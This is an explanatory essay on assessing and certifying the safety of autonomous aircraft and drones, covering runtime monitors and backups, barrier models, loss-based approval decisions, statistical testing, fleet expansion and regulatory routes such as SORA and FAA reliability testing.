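A runtime monitor checks the autonomy software in flight and hands control to a simpler backup when the aircraft approaches a limit. The monitor can be much simpler than the software it checks because it only has to detect when the current decision is becoming dangerous, not find the best one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes simplicity as a key characteristic of monitors because it makes high reliability possible.

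After an error by the autonomy, the monitor has to detect it in time and the backup has to recover the aircraft. A false alarm also hands over control, and the backup may fail then too. If every error that the monitor misses leads to a loss, the probability of losing the aircraft is

P(loss) = P(error) × [P(missed | error) + P(caught | error) × P(backup fails | caught error)] + P(no error) × P(false alarm | no error) × P(backup fails | false alarm).

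Suppose the autonomy makes a dangerous error on 1 mission in 1,000. The monitor misses 1 per cent of these errors, including those where the alarm comes too late for recovery, and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of other missions. The backup fails 2 per cent of the time after a real error and 0.1 per cent of the time after a false alarm, when nothing else is wrong. Without a monitor, there would be 1,000 losses per million missions. The first row below shows the losses with the monitor and backup.

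| Case | Missed errors | Backup fails after a real error | Backup fails after a false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Errors occur in weather where the backup fails 20% of the time | 10 | 198 | 20 | 228 |
| A more sensitive monitor, with half the misses and twice the false alarms | 5 | 20 | 40 | 65 |

The second row shows why the terms have to be conditional. A tester who tried the backup on ordinary days might measure a 2 per cent failure rate, but the autonomy may make most of its errors on days that are difficult for the backup too. In the third row, a monitor that catches more errors makes the aircraft less safe, because the extra false alarms add more risk than the extra detections remove.

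TaxiNet's image check shows how far a real detector can be from these invented figures. The published totals imply that it rejected only about 25 per cent of the images in which the network put the aircraft in the wrong band, and 13 per cent of those in which it chose the right band. Nearly half of its rejections were therefore false alarms by this standard. However, the check is meant to catch large errors, and it still made the aircraft much less likely to leave the taxiway.

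Monitoring a neural network is difficult partly because the network can be wrong with high confidence, which makes its confidence score a poor indicator of error. Ferreira and colleagues add that traditional monitors often assume that the perception system describes the surroundings correctly. If a camera network places the aircraft on the centreline when it is at the edge of the taxiway, a monitor that relies on the same estimate cannot detect the error. A monitor with a simple independent sensor avoids this problem but may be too cautious. For example, a laser on a car can detect an obstacle without distinguishing a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and braking fully for both would make the car much less useful.

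The right recovery also depends on the cause of the failure. A second camera may help if the first is faulty, but not if the network has never learned to recognise the object. A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so Ferreira and colleagues want testers to score monitors on whether they detect wrong predictions. Because a monitor may work well in fog but poorly with unfamiliar objects, the test has to include every threat that the safety analysis identifies.

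### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a monitor with a backup on F-16s since late 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g at the last moment, unless the pilot overrides it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026.

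The F-16 previously had six manual warning systems, but they often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. They also could not help an unconscious pilot, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The developers of Auto GCAS concluded that it had to be "nuisance free" and able to take control. Waiting until the last moment to act helps keep it nuisance free.

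Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped to develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that figure. Even if no equipped aircraft had hit the ground, twelve successes in twelve emergencies would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the system works in at least 78 per cent of emergencies. Demonstrating 98 per cent with the same confidence would take 149 successes without a failure.

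A list of saves also leaves out the emergencies the system missed and the occasions when it pulled up for no reason. An analyst would need both counts and the flight hours to use the formula. Some of the pilots might also have recovered without help.

Tests provide more data on recovery. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one flight-test campaign included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. If all of them worked, the failure rate in those conditions would be below about 0.2 per cent. But the test team flew towards the ground on purpose, presumably with working navigation equipment.

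The system relies on GPS and a terrain database, as AFRL notes, so a navigation failure like the one near Kunsan could disorient the pilot and disable the protection at the same time. The risk would be greater on an autonomous aircraft because the autonomy software may well use the same position data as its monitor, whereas a pilot losing consciousness has no effect on the terrain map.

### One emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

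Garmin Autoland can take full control of a flight when a pilot or passenger presses a button, or automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. More than 2,500 aircraft have it, but only one activation in a real emergency has been recorded since it was certified in 2020 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

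On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and Autoland engaged automatically. The system broadcast "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. They left it on and monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned, and it landed the aircraft safely. The operator attributed their decision to cloud, mountains, icing and the unexplained loss of pressure, and said the system was all-or-nothing.

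This activation is hard to score because the system correctly detected the loss of pressure but falsely indicated that the pilots were incapacitated. It landed the aircraft successfully in difficult conditions, but with two pilots on board as a further backup, which an aircraft without a crew would lack.

One success is almost no evidence of how likely the next is. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate in real emergencies could be as high as 95 per cent, so trust in the system has to rest on its certification tests. The fleet's record is more informative about unwanted activations. If the fleet had flown 500,000 hours with at most one unwanted activation, the rate would be below about 1 in 100,000 hours at the same confidence level. The true number of hours may be quite different, and the public record may omit activations that a pilot quickly cancelled.

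### Barriers outside the aircraft

Some safeguards are not on the aircraft, such as a ground radar that detects other traffic or an operator who can end the flight. A barrier model includes these in the same calculation as the onboard safeguards. Analysts usually draw the model as a "bow tie". The central event is a loss of control over some danger, such as two aircraft getting too close. Threats that could cause it are on the left, and its consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers are between the threats and the central event, and recovery barriers are between that event and the consequences.

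Denney, Pai and Johnson, in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, apply this to NASA flights of small drones beyond their operators' sight, in airspace that piloted aircraft also used. They define a barrier's integrity as the probability that it does not fail dangerously. If a threat leads to a collision only when every barrier fails, and the barriers are independent, then

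P(collision) = P(threat) × (1 − integrity of barrier 1) × (1 − integrity of barrier 2) × …

| Barrier | Integrity | Probability of dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based surveillance | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Avoidance manoeuvres | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Emergency procedures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent flight abort | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Piloting actions | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the last column gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, so one threat in 200 million would get past all five barriers. The integrities are order-of-magnitude estimates based on failure data, simulation, manufacturers' specifications and cautious assumptions. If the four smaller failure probabilities were each three times too low, the product would be 81 times too low.

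A shared cause could matter far more. Suppose that in 1 case in 1,000 a ground power cut disables the surveillance, the avoidance manoeuvres that depend on it, and the pilot's controls. The flight abort and the emergency procedures would then be the only protection, and the probability that all five barriers fail would be about

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or 100 times the original figure. If the abort needed the same power supply, the probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁴.

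Denney and colleagues acknowledge that barriers can fail from a shared cause, and propose modelling this with a Bayesian network, where an event such as the power cut can affect several barriers at once. The network could also hold ranges of values and update them from flight records. Their worked example instead multiplies single values as if the barriers were independent.

They also warn that it is hard to justify an integrity value for software or human action. One option is to assume that such a barrier is as likely to fail as to work, then calculate how much protection the other barriers would have to provide. Making that assumption for the piloting actions would raise the product from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is a small change compared with the effect of the power cut.

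Points-based schemes can contain the same assumption of independence. In the 2017 version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method from an international group of aviation authorities, a drone operation is given a ground risk class, and each safeguard subtracts points from it. An operation in class 7 with safeguards worth 2 points and 1 point ends in class 4. Denney and colleagues object that the classes are only ranks, so the difference between 7 and 6 need not equal the difference between 5 and 4. They suggest treating the points as base-ten logarithms. Adding points would then mean multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

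A barrier against one hazard can create another. Clothier, Denney and Pai, in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, identify two primary hazards: a collision with a piloted aircraft, and a drone or its parts hitting people or structures on the ground. A flight abort that brings the drone down at once reduces the risk of collision but may increase the risk on the ground, so its integrity of 0.999 is a benefit only where the ground below is likely to be empty.

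## From a probability to a certification decision

A drone with a 1 per cent chance of crashing on each mission might be acceptable over open sea and unacceptable over a school. Perez and colleagues (2012) regarded their probabilities as only part of a certification decision, because the authority also has to consider the consequences of failure, which depend on the mission. They suggested that an aircraft for search and rescue at sea could have a less demanding requirement than one for monitoring bushfires, and they left the authorities to set the thresholds. Lum, Gauksheim and colleagues (2011) argued that a relatively unreliable unmanned aircraft can operate safely if the risk to bystanders on the ground is low enough.

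### Approve or refuse

In 2013 Perez and colleagues combined the probabilities with a loss function and "normative" decision-making, which means following rules for how a rational person ought to choose. The usual rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × loss from that outcome.

Suppose a mission is worth $500, so refusing it loses $500. If the authority approves it, the drone crashes with probability p. A crash destroys the $20,000 drone and kills someone with probability h, and the authority counts a death as a loss of $10 million. Approval is the better choice when

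p × (20,000 + 10,000,000 × h) < 500.

| Area below | Chance that a crash kills someone | Expected loss per crash | Highest acceptable crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 1 in 100,000 | $20,100 | 1 in 40 |
| Farmland | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | 1 in 60 |
| Suburb | 1 in 100 | $120,000 | 1 in 240 |
| Dense crowd | 1 in 2 | $5,020,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

These amounts are invented, but they show what the threshold depends on. Over the sea, nearly all the loss is the drone itself, which the operator already has good reason to protect. If the authority counted only harm to other people, the expected loss per crash there would be $100, and even a drone that crashed on every mission would pass. Over the crowd, leaving out the price of the drone would barely change the threshold. The threshold also depends on the value of the mission, so for a delivery worth $5, every limit in the table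 would be 100 times stricter.

Weighting breaches by their losses also corrects the 2012 formula's treatment of a brief excursion as equal to a crash. The surf-monitoring aircraft broke its horizontal position limit on 24 per cent of approaches and its bank-angle limit on 2.6 per cent. If straying from the path costs $50 for a repeated pass, and every breach of the bank limit destroys a $20,000 aircraft, the expected losses per approach are $12 and $526, so the position index has the worst score but adds the least to the expected loss.

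An authority can usually do more than approve or refuse a whole application. Suppose the drone crashes on 1 mission in 100, and the applicant wants to fly 60 per cent of its missions over farmland and the rest over suburbs. The expected loss from crashes is $300 per mission over farmland and $1,200 over suburbs, an average of $660. That is more than the $500 benefit of each mission, so the authority should refuse the application as it stands. Approving only the farmland missions is better than approving or refusing all of them, because the benefit of each farmland mission exceeds its expected loss by $200.

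The arithmetic adds gains and losses no matter who receives them. A customer may get the $500 while a stranger under the flight path bears the risk, and many people would reject that exchange even if the total were positive. An authority could address this by also limiting the risk to any one person. Refusing certification also harms people, though they are harder to identify. The National Academies found far more examples of publicly useful drone missions that risk-averse regulation had prevented than of missions that had gone ahead.

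### When the failure rate is uncertain

The example treats the crash probability as known, but an authority has only an estimate. Washington, Clothier and Williams (2017), in *A Bayesian approach to system safety assessment and compliance assessment*, treat a compliance finding as a decision under uncertainty. The regulator considers the whole distribution of plausible failure rates, together with the consequences of wrongly approving and wrongly refusing. They illustrate the approach with a civil unmanned aircraft and argue that it would make findings more objective and transparent, although it would depart significantly from current aviation practice.

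The usual alternative is to compare a single estimate of the failure rate with the limit. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Part A has failed 8 times in a million hours and part B 80 times in 10 million. Both have an estimated rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, so both pass. But with a standard prior that adds almost no information, the probability that the true rate is within the limit is 73 per cent for A and 98 per cent for B.

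How high that probability must be depends on the costs. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the rule for accepting a manufacturing process. If a correct decision costs nothing, acceptance is the better choice when

P(compliant) ≥ cost of wrongly approving ÷ (cost of wrongly approving + cost of wrongly refusing).

If wrongly approving an aircraft is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the threshold for approval is a 90 per cent probability of acceptable safety. B meets this threshold, but A does not, at least until A's maker has collected more hours.

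In *Evaluation of Off-Nominal Performance and Reliability of a Distributed Electric Propulsion Aircraft* (2021), Bendarkar, Sarojini and colleagues applied this kind of decision to the X-57, an experimental electric aircraft that NASA designed to have two main motors at the wingtips and twelve smaller ones along the wing. They used a flight model to grade how serious each component's failure would be, and this grade set the component's limit. They combined old and recent records to get a distribution for each component's failure rate. The table gives five of the eight components, with average rates from the published distributions.

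| Component | Limit per hour | Average estimated rate | Probability of compliance | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main battery | 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | About 0 | Non-compliant |
| Main motor | 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | About 0 | Non-compliant |
| Main motor's inverter | 10⁻⁵ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.45 | Non-compliant |
| Main motor's pre-charger | 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | Compliant |
| Power bus | 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.99997 | Compliant |

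Their loss function gives −2 (a gain) for a correct finding, 4 for wrongly finding a part compliant and 1 for wrongly finding it non-compliant. If P is the probability of compliance, the expected losses are

find compliant: −2P + 4(1 − P) = 4 − 6P

find non-compliant: P − 2(1 − P) = 3P − 2.

The two are equal at P = 2/3. Bendarkar and colleagues state a threshold of 0.857, which doesn't follow from the losses they assign, but no component's P falls between the two values, so the findings are the same with either threshold.

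Two-thirds is a low threshold for an aircraft, since a part could pass with a one in three chance of breaking its limit. Bendarkar and colleagues present their losses only as an example that decision makers can change. With a threshold of 0.95, the pre-charger would fail, because its exact probability is 0.94999. They found no failure data for pre-chargers, so they built the distribution from records of resistors and switches, giving the switch data a weight of 20 per cent. A slightly different weight could have changed the finding.

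A table with only two true states also assigns the same loss to a part that narrowly exceeds its limit as to one that far exceeds it. The inverter's average failure rate is 6 per cent above its limit, and the battery's is nearly 60 times its limit. The regulator could instead make the loss grow with the failure rate. If the loss is proportional to the rate, because each failure does the same expected harm, only the average rate matters. Parts A and B have averages of 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ under the same prior, so they would do almost equal expected harm even though A is much less likely to comply. A regulator who demands 90 per cent confidence therefore gives up some benefit in exchange for certainty. That may be reasonable if a very bad outcome would do harm out of proportion to the number of accidents, for example by ending public acceptance of drones. The uncertainty about A also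 makes further testing more valuable, since more test hours could still change the decision.

### The independent tester's job

The authority is responsible for setting the losses because they express how much harm the public should accept. The probabilities can come from an independent tester like those in the offshore industry, as Perez and colleagues suggested, but their proposal doesn't specify most of the rules the tester would follow.

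Some of those rules appear in a scheme from TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company that has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's three core requirements. The developer needs a precise statistical definition of the domain where the system will work, and minimum performance requirements that reflect the risk. The system must then pass a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. For a drone, the domain would be the operating envelope with a probability for each condition, and the minimum performance could come from a loss calculation like the one above.

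The statistical test determines how many failures the tester can tolerate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone stays within limits on at least 95 per cent of missions, the tester needs 59 runs with no failures, 93 with one or 124 with two. Showing the same for 99 per cent of missions takes 299 runs with no failures. These numbers apply only if the tester samples conditions in the proportions in which they really occur, instead of running each equally often and weighting the results.

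The authority and the tester could agree on the conditions and weights and publish them, since developers should prepare for realistic weather. The individual runs have to stay secret. Suppose a drone succeeds on 95 per cent of missions and fails 5 of 100 test runs. If the developer sees those 5 runs, patches the software for the gusts and sensor faults in them, and repeats the same test, the drone can score 100 out of 100 while its real success rate has barely changed. Perez and colleagues recommended that developers use the same evaluation during design, which is sensible only if the final test uses new runs. The tester can draw these at random after the developer has handed over the finished software.

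Repeated attempts raise a drone's chance of passing by luck, even if each attempt uses new runs. If the pass mark is 98 successes in 100 runs, a drone with a true success rate of 95 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of passing on one attempt and a 72 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. The tester therefore has to report every attempt, including those made with other testers.

Learned software also carries a risk of "data leakage", in which information from the test data gets into development. For example, a tester might assemble camera images of a runway without knowing that the developer trained the network on other frames from the same flights. The network would then seem to perform better than it does. Schweighofer and colleagues list data leakage among the common pitfalls in their audits, along with poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of checks for changes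 in the data over time.

To rule out leakage, someone has to compare the test data with the training data, which conflicts with a pure black-box test that lets manufacturers keep their designs secret. TÜV Austria's auditors also examine how the developer gathered its data, built the model and monitors the system in use, and how competent its team is. An aviation tester could make these checks under a confidentiality agreement and still publish results for each condition. Those results would reveal little about the design, although they could show competitors where the aircraft is weak.

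The simulator raises a similar conflict of interest. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best and has the flight recordings, but it benefits if the simulated air is calmer than real air. The manufacturer could build the aircraft model from some of its flights, and the tester could check the model against others, preferably including flights that the tester chose. If the tester supplies the simulator, the authority should have somebody else check it, since the tester would otherwise be checking its own work.

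A useful report would give the software version, the number of runs and failures in each condition, the weights, and how far the simulator differed from real flights. The authority needs the results for each condition, not just an overall figure such as the surf-monitoring aircraft's 0.76, if it wants to restrict the approval instead of refusing it.

Letting manufacturers choose and pay their testers can undermine certification. A manufacturer can respond to a bad result by hiring a different tester next time, so testers have a reason to be lenient even if nobody acts dishonestly. The authority could weaken this incentive by collecting the fee and assigning the tester itself, but the fee would still burden small manufacturers more than large ones, which can spread it over many aircraft.

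### Starting with a small fleet

Some unsafe aircraft will pass even careful testing. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of how to certify AI agents, concludes that such errors make monitoring, liability and suspension rules necessary after certification. It also shows that demanding high confidence in effect sets a stricter standard, so reducing wrong approvals increases wrong refusals. One way to ease this trade-off is to approve a few aircraft first and base later decisions on their record.

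Bishop and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how fast such an expansion can go. If the engineers are 92 per cent sure beforehand that a vehicle's design has no dangerous faults, a period of safe operation gives 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle will stay safe for a further period about five times as long. Their example is an autonomous vehicle for a controlled place such as a mine or factory.

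The operator starts with 5 vehicles for 24 months. If there are no mishaps, these 120 vehicle-months justify another 600. A fleet that stayed at 5 vehicles would take ten years to accumulate them. If the operator adds 10 vehicles a month, the fleet accumulates 5t + 5t² further vehicle-months in t months and reaches 600 after about 10 months. By then the clean record is six times as long, so it supports a much longer period. Bishop and colleagues found that adding only 3 vehicles a month for the first year could soften the sudden drop from ten years to 10 months, keeping the period of confidence above 15 months.

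If a fleet grows steadily from zero, its total operation rises with the square of time, so it reaches six times its present total at √6, or 2.45, times its present age. After one clean year, the operator can therefore be confident about the next 1.45 years. Speeding up production shortens that period. In one example, quadrupling output after five years cuts the period from 7.2 years to 4.5, and it takes three more clean years to recover.

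Bishop and colleagues make weaker assumptions for cars on public roads. Under these assumptions, a clean record justifies only three times as much further driving as the cars have already done, so a test fleet could grow from 1 car to 3 and then 9 in successive months. The 13 car-months driven by then would justify another 39, or 4.3 months for the 9 cars.

The first stage is the least protected because there is no operating record to extrapolate from. Confidence in it can rest only on the engineers' prior belief, which is 92 per cent for the mine vehicle and 80 per cent for the car. An aviation authority could compensate by starting over farmland, where a crash costs a quarter as much as one over a suburb, by the figures in the first table. But the record carries over only if later flying is similar. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter performance from summer operation,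 and months of flying over open fields would provide little evidence about the risk from overhead cables.

The calculation no longer applies after a single mishap, because the mishap disproves the belief that there are no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this a reasonable response early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million km, an accident in the first 100,000 km is a strong warning. Later, the same response is too harsh, since a car that exactly meets that target has about a 50 per cent chance of an accident within its first 70 million km. They did not yet have a method for the period after the first mishap but before there are enough mishaps for ordinary statistics.

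Regulators of other products also have to decide when to intervene. *Regulator Loss Functions and Hierarchical Modeling for Safety Decision Making* compares hospitals' rates of harm from medical devices with the rates expected for their patients, then averages the regulator's losses over the uncertainty in that comparison. An aviation authority could do the same with drone mishaps, so that a weak signal would lead to suspension if the potential harm was great and to closer monitoring if it was small.

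### What survives a software update

All these calculations assume the aircraft stays the same, but manufacturers may update drone software often. An update affects some of the evidence more than the rest.

| Evidence | After an update to the autonomy |
|---|---|
| Weather and traffic probabilities | Still valid if the missions stay the same |
| Component failure rates | Still valid unless the new software works the parts harder |
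| Simulator | Still valid for the same airframe, but needs checking if the software uses sensor data in a new way |
| Coverage probabilities | Need new test runs |
| Record in service | Counts only if the new version is at least as safe |

The last row is the hardest to settle. Bishop and colleagues argue that if the manufacturer can convincingly show that an update does not reduce safety, the old version's record can be used for the new one, and any error will be on the cautious side. Confidence that the update does not reduce safety can also be expressed as a probability. Suppose a clean record gives 94 per cent confidence in the next 5,000 flights, and engineers are 95 per cent sure that the update is no worse, whatever the quality of the old version. Confidence in the updated version is then at least 0.95 × 0.94, or 89 per cent. After five such updates with no new flights in between,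 this lower bound drops to 73 per cent.

A tester can support the claim by running both versions through the same missions with identical gusts and faults. If the new version fails in none of 10,000 runs where the old one succeeded, new failures probably affect fewer than 3 missions in 10,000. That bound is useful for a position tolerance but far too weak for a catastrophic failure. It also depends on the simulator including whatever the update changed. The update behind the MK30 crashes in Oregon made a height sensor more error-prone, and a simulator that always supplied the correct height would have missed the problem.

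Fixing a fault is usually a reason for more confidence. Bishop and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if developers have some chance of removing the defect behind each accident or near miss, the expected total number of accidents over the system's life has a limit. They doubt that this always holds for machine learning, where retraining to correct one error may introduce others and the failure rate may fluctuate without a clear trend.

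A manufacturer could update the autonomy while keeping a simple safety monitor unchanged. The evidence that the monitor's code is correct would still hold, but the monitor's success rate might fall because the new autonomy could make mistakes that it is worse at catching. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. The tester would have to run the old monitor with the new software to estimate its success rate again.

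### How the FAA estimates failure for new rockets

An authority deciding how much an older version's flights should count for a new one can look to space launch, where a vehicle may never have flown. Washington and colleagues say their Bayesian approach is already well established in space launch and nuclear power. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft advisory circular on launch and re-entry licences, explains how an operator can estimate the chance that the whole vehicle fails.

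Under the regulation, the operator of a vehicle with fewer than two flights bases the estimate on the record of vehicles that others developed and launched in similar circumstances. Once the vehicle has flown at least twice, the estimate has to account for its own flights.

A simplified calculation, which is not the FAA's, shows how much the choice of similar vehicles matters. Suppose 5 of 10 comparable first launches failed. The rule of succession gives a new rocket a failure probability of 6/12, or 0.5. If it then flies twice without failing, the estimate is 6/14, or 0.43, when the 10 earlier launches count in full, and 1/4, or 0.25, when they are ignored. After 50 flights without a failure, the two estimates are 0.10 and 0.02. An authority could treat an updated drone the same way, using the old version as the similar vehicle and giving its flight record a weight that depends on how much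 the software changed.

The FAA circular also divides the flight into phases and distinguishes two kinds of failure probability. The "conditional" probability is the chance of failure in a phase given that all earlier phases succeeded, while the "observed" probability is the chance, measured from the start of the operation, that the flight fails in that phase. If the first stage fails on 10 per cent of flights and the second fails on 10 per cent of the flights that reach it, the observed probabilities are 10 and 9 per cent, and the total is 19 per cent. The phases matter because debris from a failure in each falls in a different place. A delivery drone could have separate failure probabilities for leaving its depot, crossing a suburb and descending into a garden.

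The operator uses these probabilities to calculate the danger from debris, explosions and toxic releases. The FAA already requires this calculation for rockets, and it is close to the loss calculation that Perez and colleagues proposed. It can work with a rough estimate from a handful of flights because launches are rare and operators can fly rockets over the sea or empty land.

A delivery drone flies over people every day. With the losses assumed earlier, a $5 delivery over a suburb would need a crash probability below 1 in 24,000, and showing that takes about 72,000 flights without a crash. No rocket will fly that often, but 100 drones each making 20 flights a day could complete the flights in 36 days, if the operator had a test site that was similar enough to the suburb and where a crash would harm no one.

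## What regulators accept as evidence in 2026

Amazon says it made more than 6,300 test flights with its MK30 delivery drone before customer deliveries began in late 2024. That is less than a tenth of the 72,000 crash-free flights needed under the loss calculation for a $5 delivery over a suburb. Regulators compensate for the shortfall by limiting where the aircraft may fly and by accepting evidence of careful development and sometimes the manufacturer's own declaration. None of the approval routes below requires an applicant to combine component failures, weather and the autonomous system's decisions into one probability.

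| Route | Numerical parts | Substitutes for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) | Rate of losing control, failure probabilities for equipment, risk ratio for avoiding traffic | Broad classes for population and air traffic, development assurance for software, some declarations |
| FAA durability and reliability testing | Flight hours without a failure | Demonstrations of selected faults, limits on place and weather |
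| Proposed US Part 108 rule | Limits on weight, height and population density | Manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets accepted standards |
| EASA's guidance on AI | Error on test data and a limit on the error with new data | Development process and human oversight |

### Earlier targets for drones

The scale for large aeroplanes treats a crash as catastrophic because it usually kills people on board. A drone carries nobody, so a crash may destroy only the drone. Standards bodies disagreed about how much weaker the requirements for drones should be as a result.

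Two NATO standards base the target on the aircraft. STANAG 4671, for larger military drones, allows about 10⁻⁵ catastrophic failures per flight hour in total. It assumes ten catastrophic conditions, which gives 10⁻⁶ for each, a thousand times the airliner limit. STANAG 4703 covers drones up to 150 kg. It allows a total of 10⁻⁴ per hour for those weighing up to 15 kg. Above that weight, the limit is 0.0015 divided by the take-off mass in kilograms, which is 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for the 28 kg surf-monitoring aircraft.

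The alternative is to start with the number of deaths on the ground that the public should accept and work backwards:

permitted crash rate = acceptable deaths per hour ÷ expected deaths per crash.

Suppose the acceptable rate is one death per million flight hours, and a crash kills anyone outdoors within an area of 10 m². In a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, a third of them outdoors, the expected number of deaths per crash is 0.01, so the drone may crash at most once every 10,000 hours. Over farmland with 30 people per square kilometre and the same share outdoors, it may crash once every 100 hours. The weight-based rule would set the same crash limit in both places.

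### How SORA sets a failure rate

SORA takes the second approach. An operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. The operator then finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. The two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, which sets how strict the requirements are and how much evidence the operator needs.

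*Guidance for compliance with airworthiness operational safety objectives* (2026), a draft from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), adapts version 2.5 of SORA and explains the numbers behind the levels. The goal at every level is no more than one death per million flight hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). The guidance calculates the death rate by multiplying the rate at which operators lose control of the drone by the chance that a loss of control kills someone.

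| SAIL | Chance that a loss of control kills someone | Permitted losses of control per hour | Limit for each catastrophic failure condition, per hour | Development assurance level for that condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | None |
| IV | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | D |
| V | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | C |
| VI | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | B |

Levels I and II don't require failure probabilities, because a loss of control at those levels has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing anyone. Even at level VI, the maximum allowed probability of each catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times that for an airliner.

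Each step up the scale now lowers the permitted rate by a factor of ten, which partly answers Denney and colleagues' objection that SORA's classes were only ranks with no stated numerical meaning. But steps that large are crude. Version 2.5 has a boundary at 5,000 people per square kilometre, so a drone flying over an area with 5,100 people per square kilometre may have to be ten times as reliable as one flying over an area with 4,900.

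The limit for one catastrophic condition is a tenth of the total permitted rate. CASA also counts pilot mishandling as a cause of lost control, but the equipment requirements cover only technical failures. If a drone had ten catastrophic conditions at their limits, they would use up the total permitted rate and leave no allowance for pilot mistakes.

The software gets a development assurance level, as it would in an airliner. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) therefore has a numerical target for the whole operation but no explicit coverage probability for the autonomy.

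### The same drone in the country and in a suburb

Amazon's older MK27-2 drone is 78 inches (2.0 m) wide and cruises at up to 60 knots (31 m/s). SORA 2.5 puts it in the group of aircraft up to 3 m wide and no faster than 35 m/s. The table covers a hypothetical operation of this drone below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace. The last column applies the zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence.

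| Area below | Ground risk class | Air risk class | SAIL | Permitted losses of control | Failure-free hours needed to demonstrate this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, under 50 people per km² | 4 | b | III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Suburb, under 5,000 people per km², with a parachute | 5 | c | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| The same suburb, without a parachute | 6 | c | V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

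A parachute lowers the ground risk class by one if it makes a crash about ten times less likely to kill someone. The operator is then allowed to lose control of the drone ten times as often for the same expected number of deaths. Adding a parachute is probably much easier than showing that the rest of the drone is ten times as reliable.

For air risk, the system for avoiding other aircraft must have a risk ratio of no more than 0.66 in class b, 0.33 in class c and 0.1 in class d. How often the drone meets other aircraft affects this limit only through the choice of class.

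CASA agrees on a number of test flight hours with the manufacturer, scaled to the assurance level and the intended use, instead of requiring the full 30,000 or 300,000. The drone has to complete those hours without any failure that could lead to loss of control, loss of flight or an unplanned landing. The manufacturer also has to follow a recognised design standard and assess the effects of each failure. CASA lists both NATO standards among those that might be suitable.

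How closely CASA checks the evidence depends on the level. At level IV, the manufacturer can declare that it has met the design standard, and CASA may ask for supporting evidence. For system safety at this level, CASA itself assesses the analysis and the software evidence. Manufacturers can use validated simulation for some requirements, including virtual tests of the algorithms that detect and avoid other aircraft. They could estimate coverage probabilities from these tests, although the draft does not require them to average those probabilities over the weather and faults possible during a whole mission.

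### FAA durability and reliability testing

The FAA relies more on test flights. Its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the MK27-2 require Amazon to fly the drone throughout its operating envelope, in every phase of flight, and with the largest number of drones per pilot that Amazon wants approved. Amazon asked for up to 20. The drone fails the tests if it goes out of control, leaves its permitted area, cannot complete the flight as planned, or makes an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone. A commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the FAA replied that none would be.

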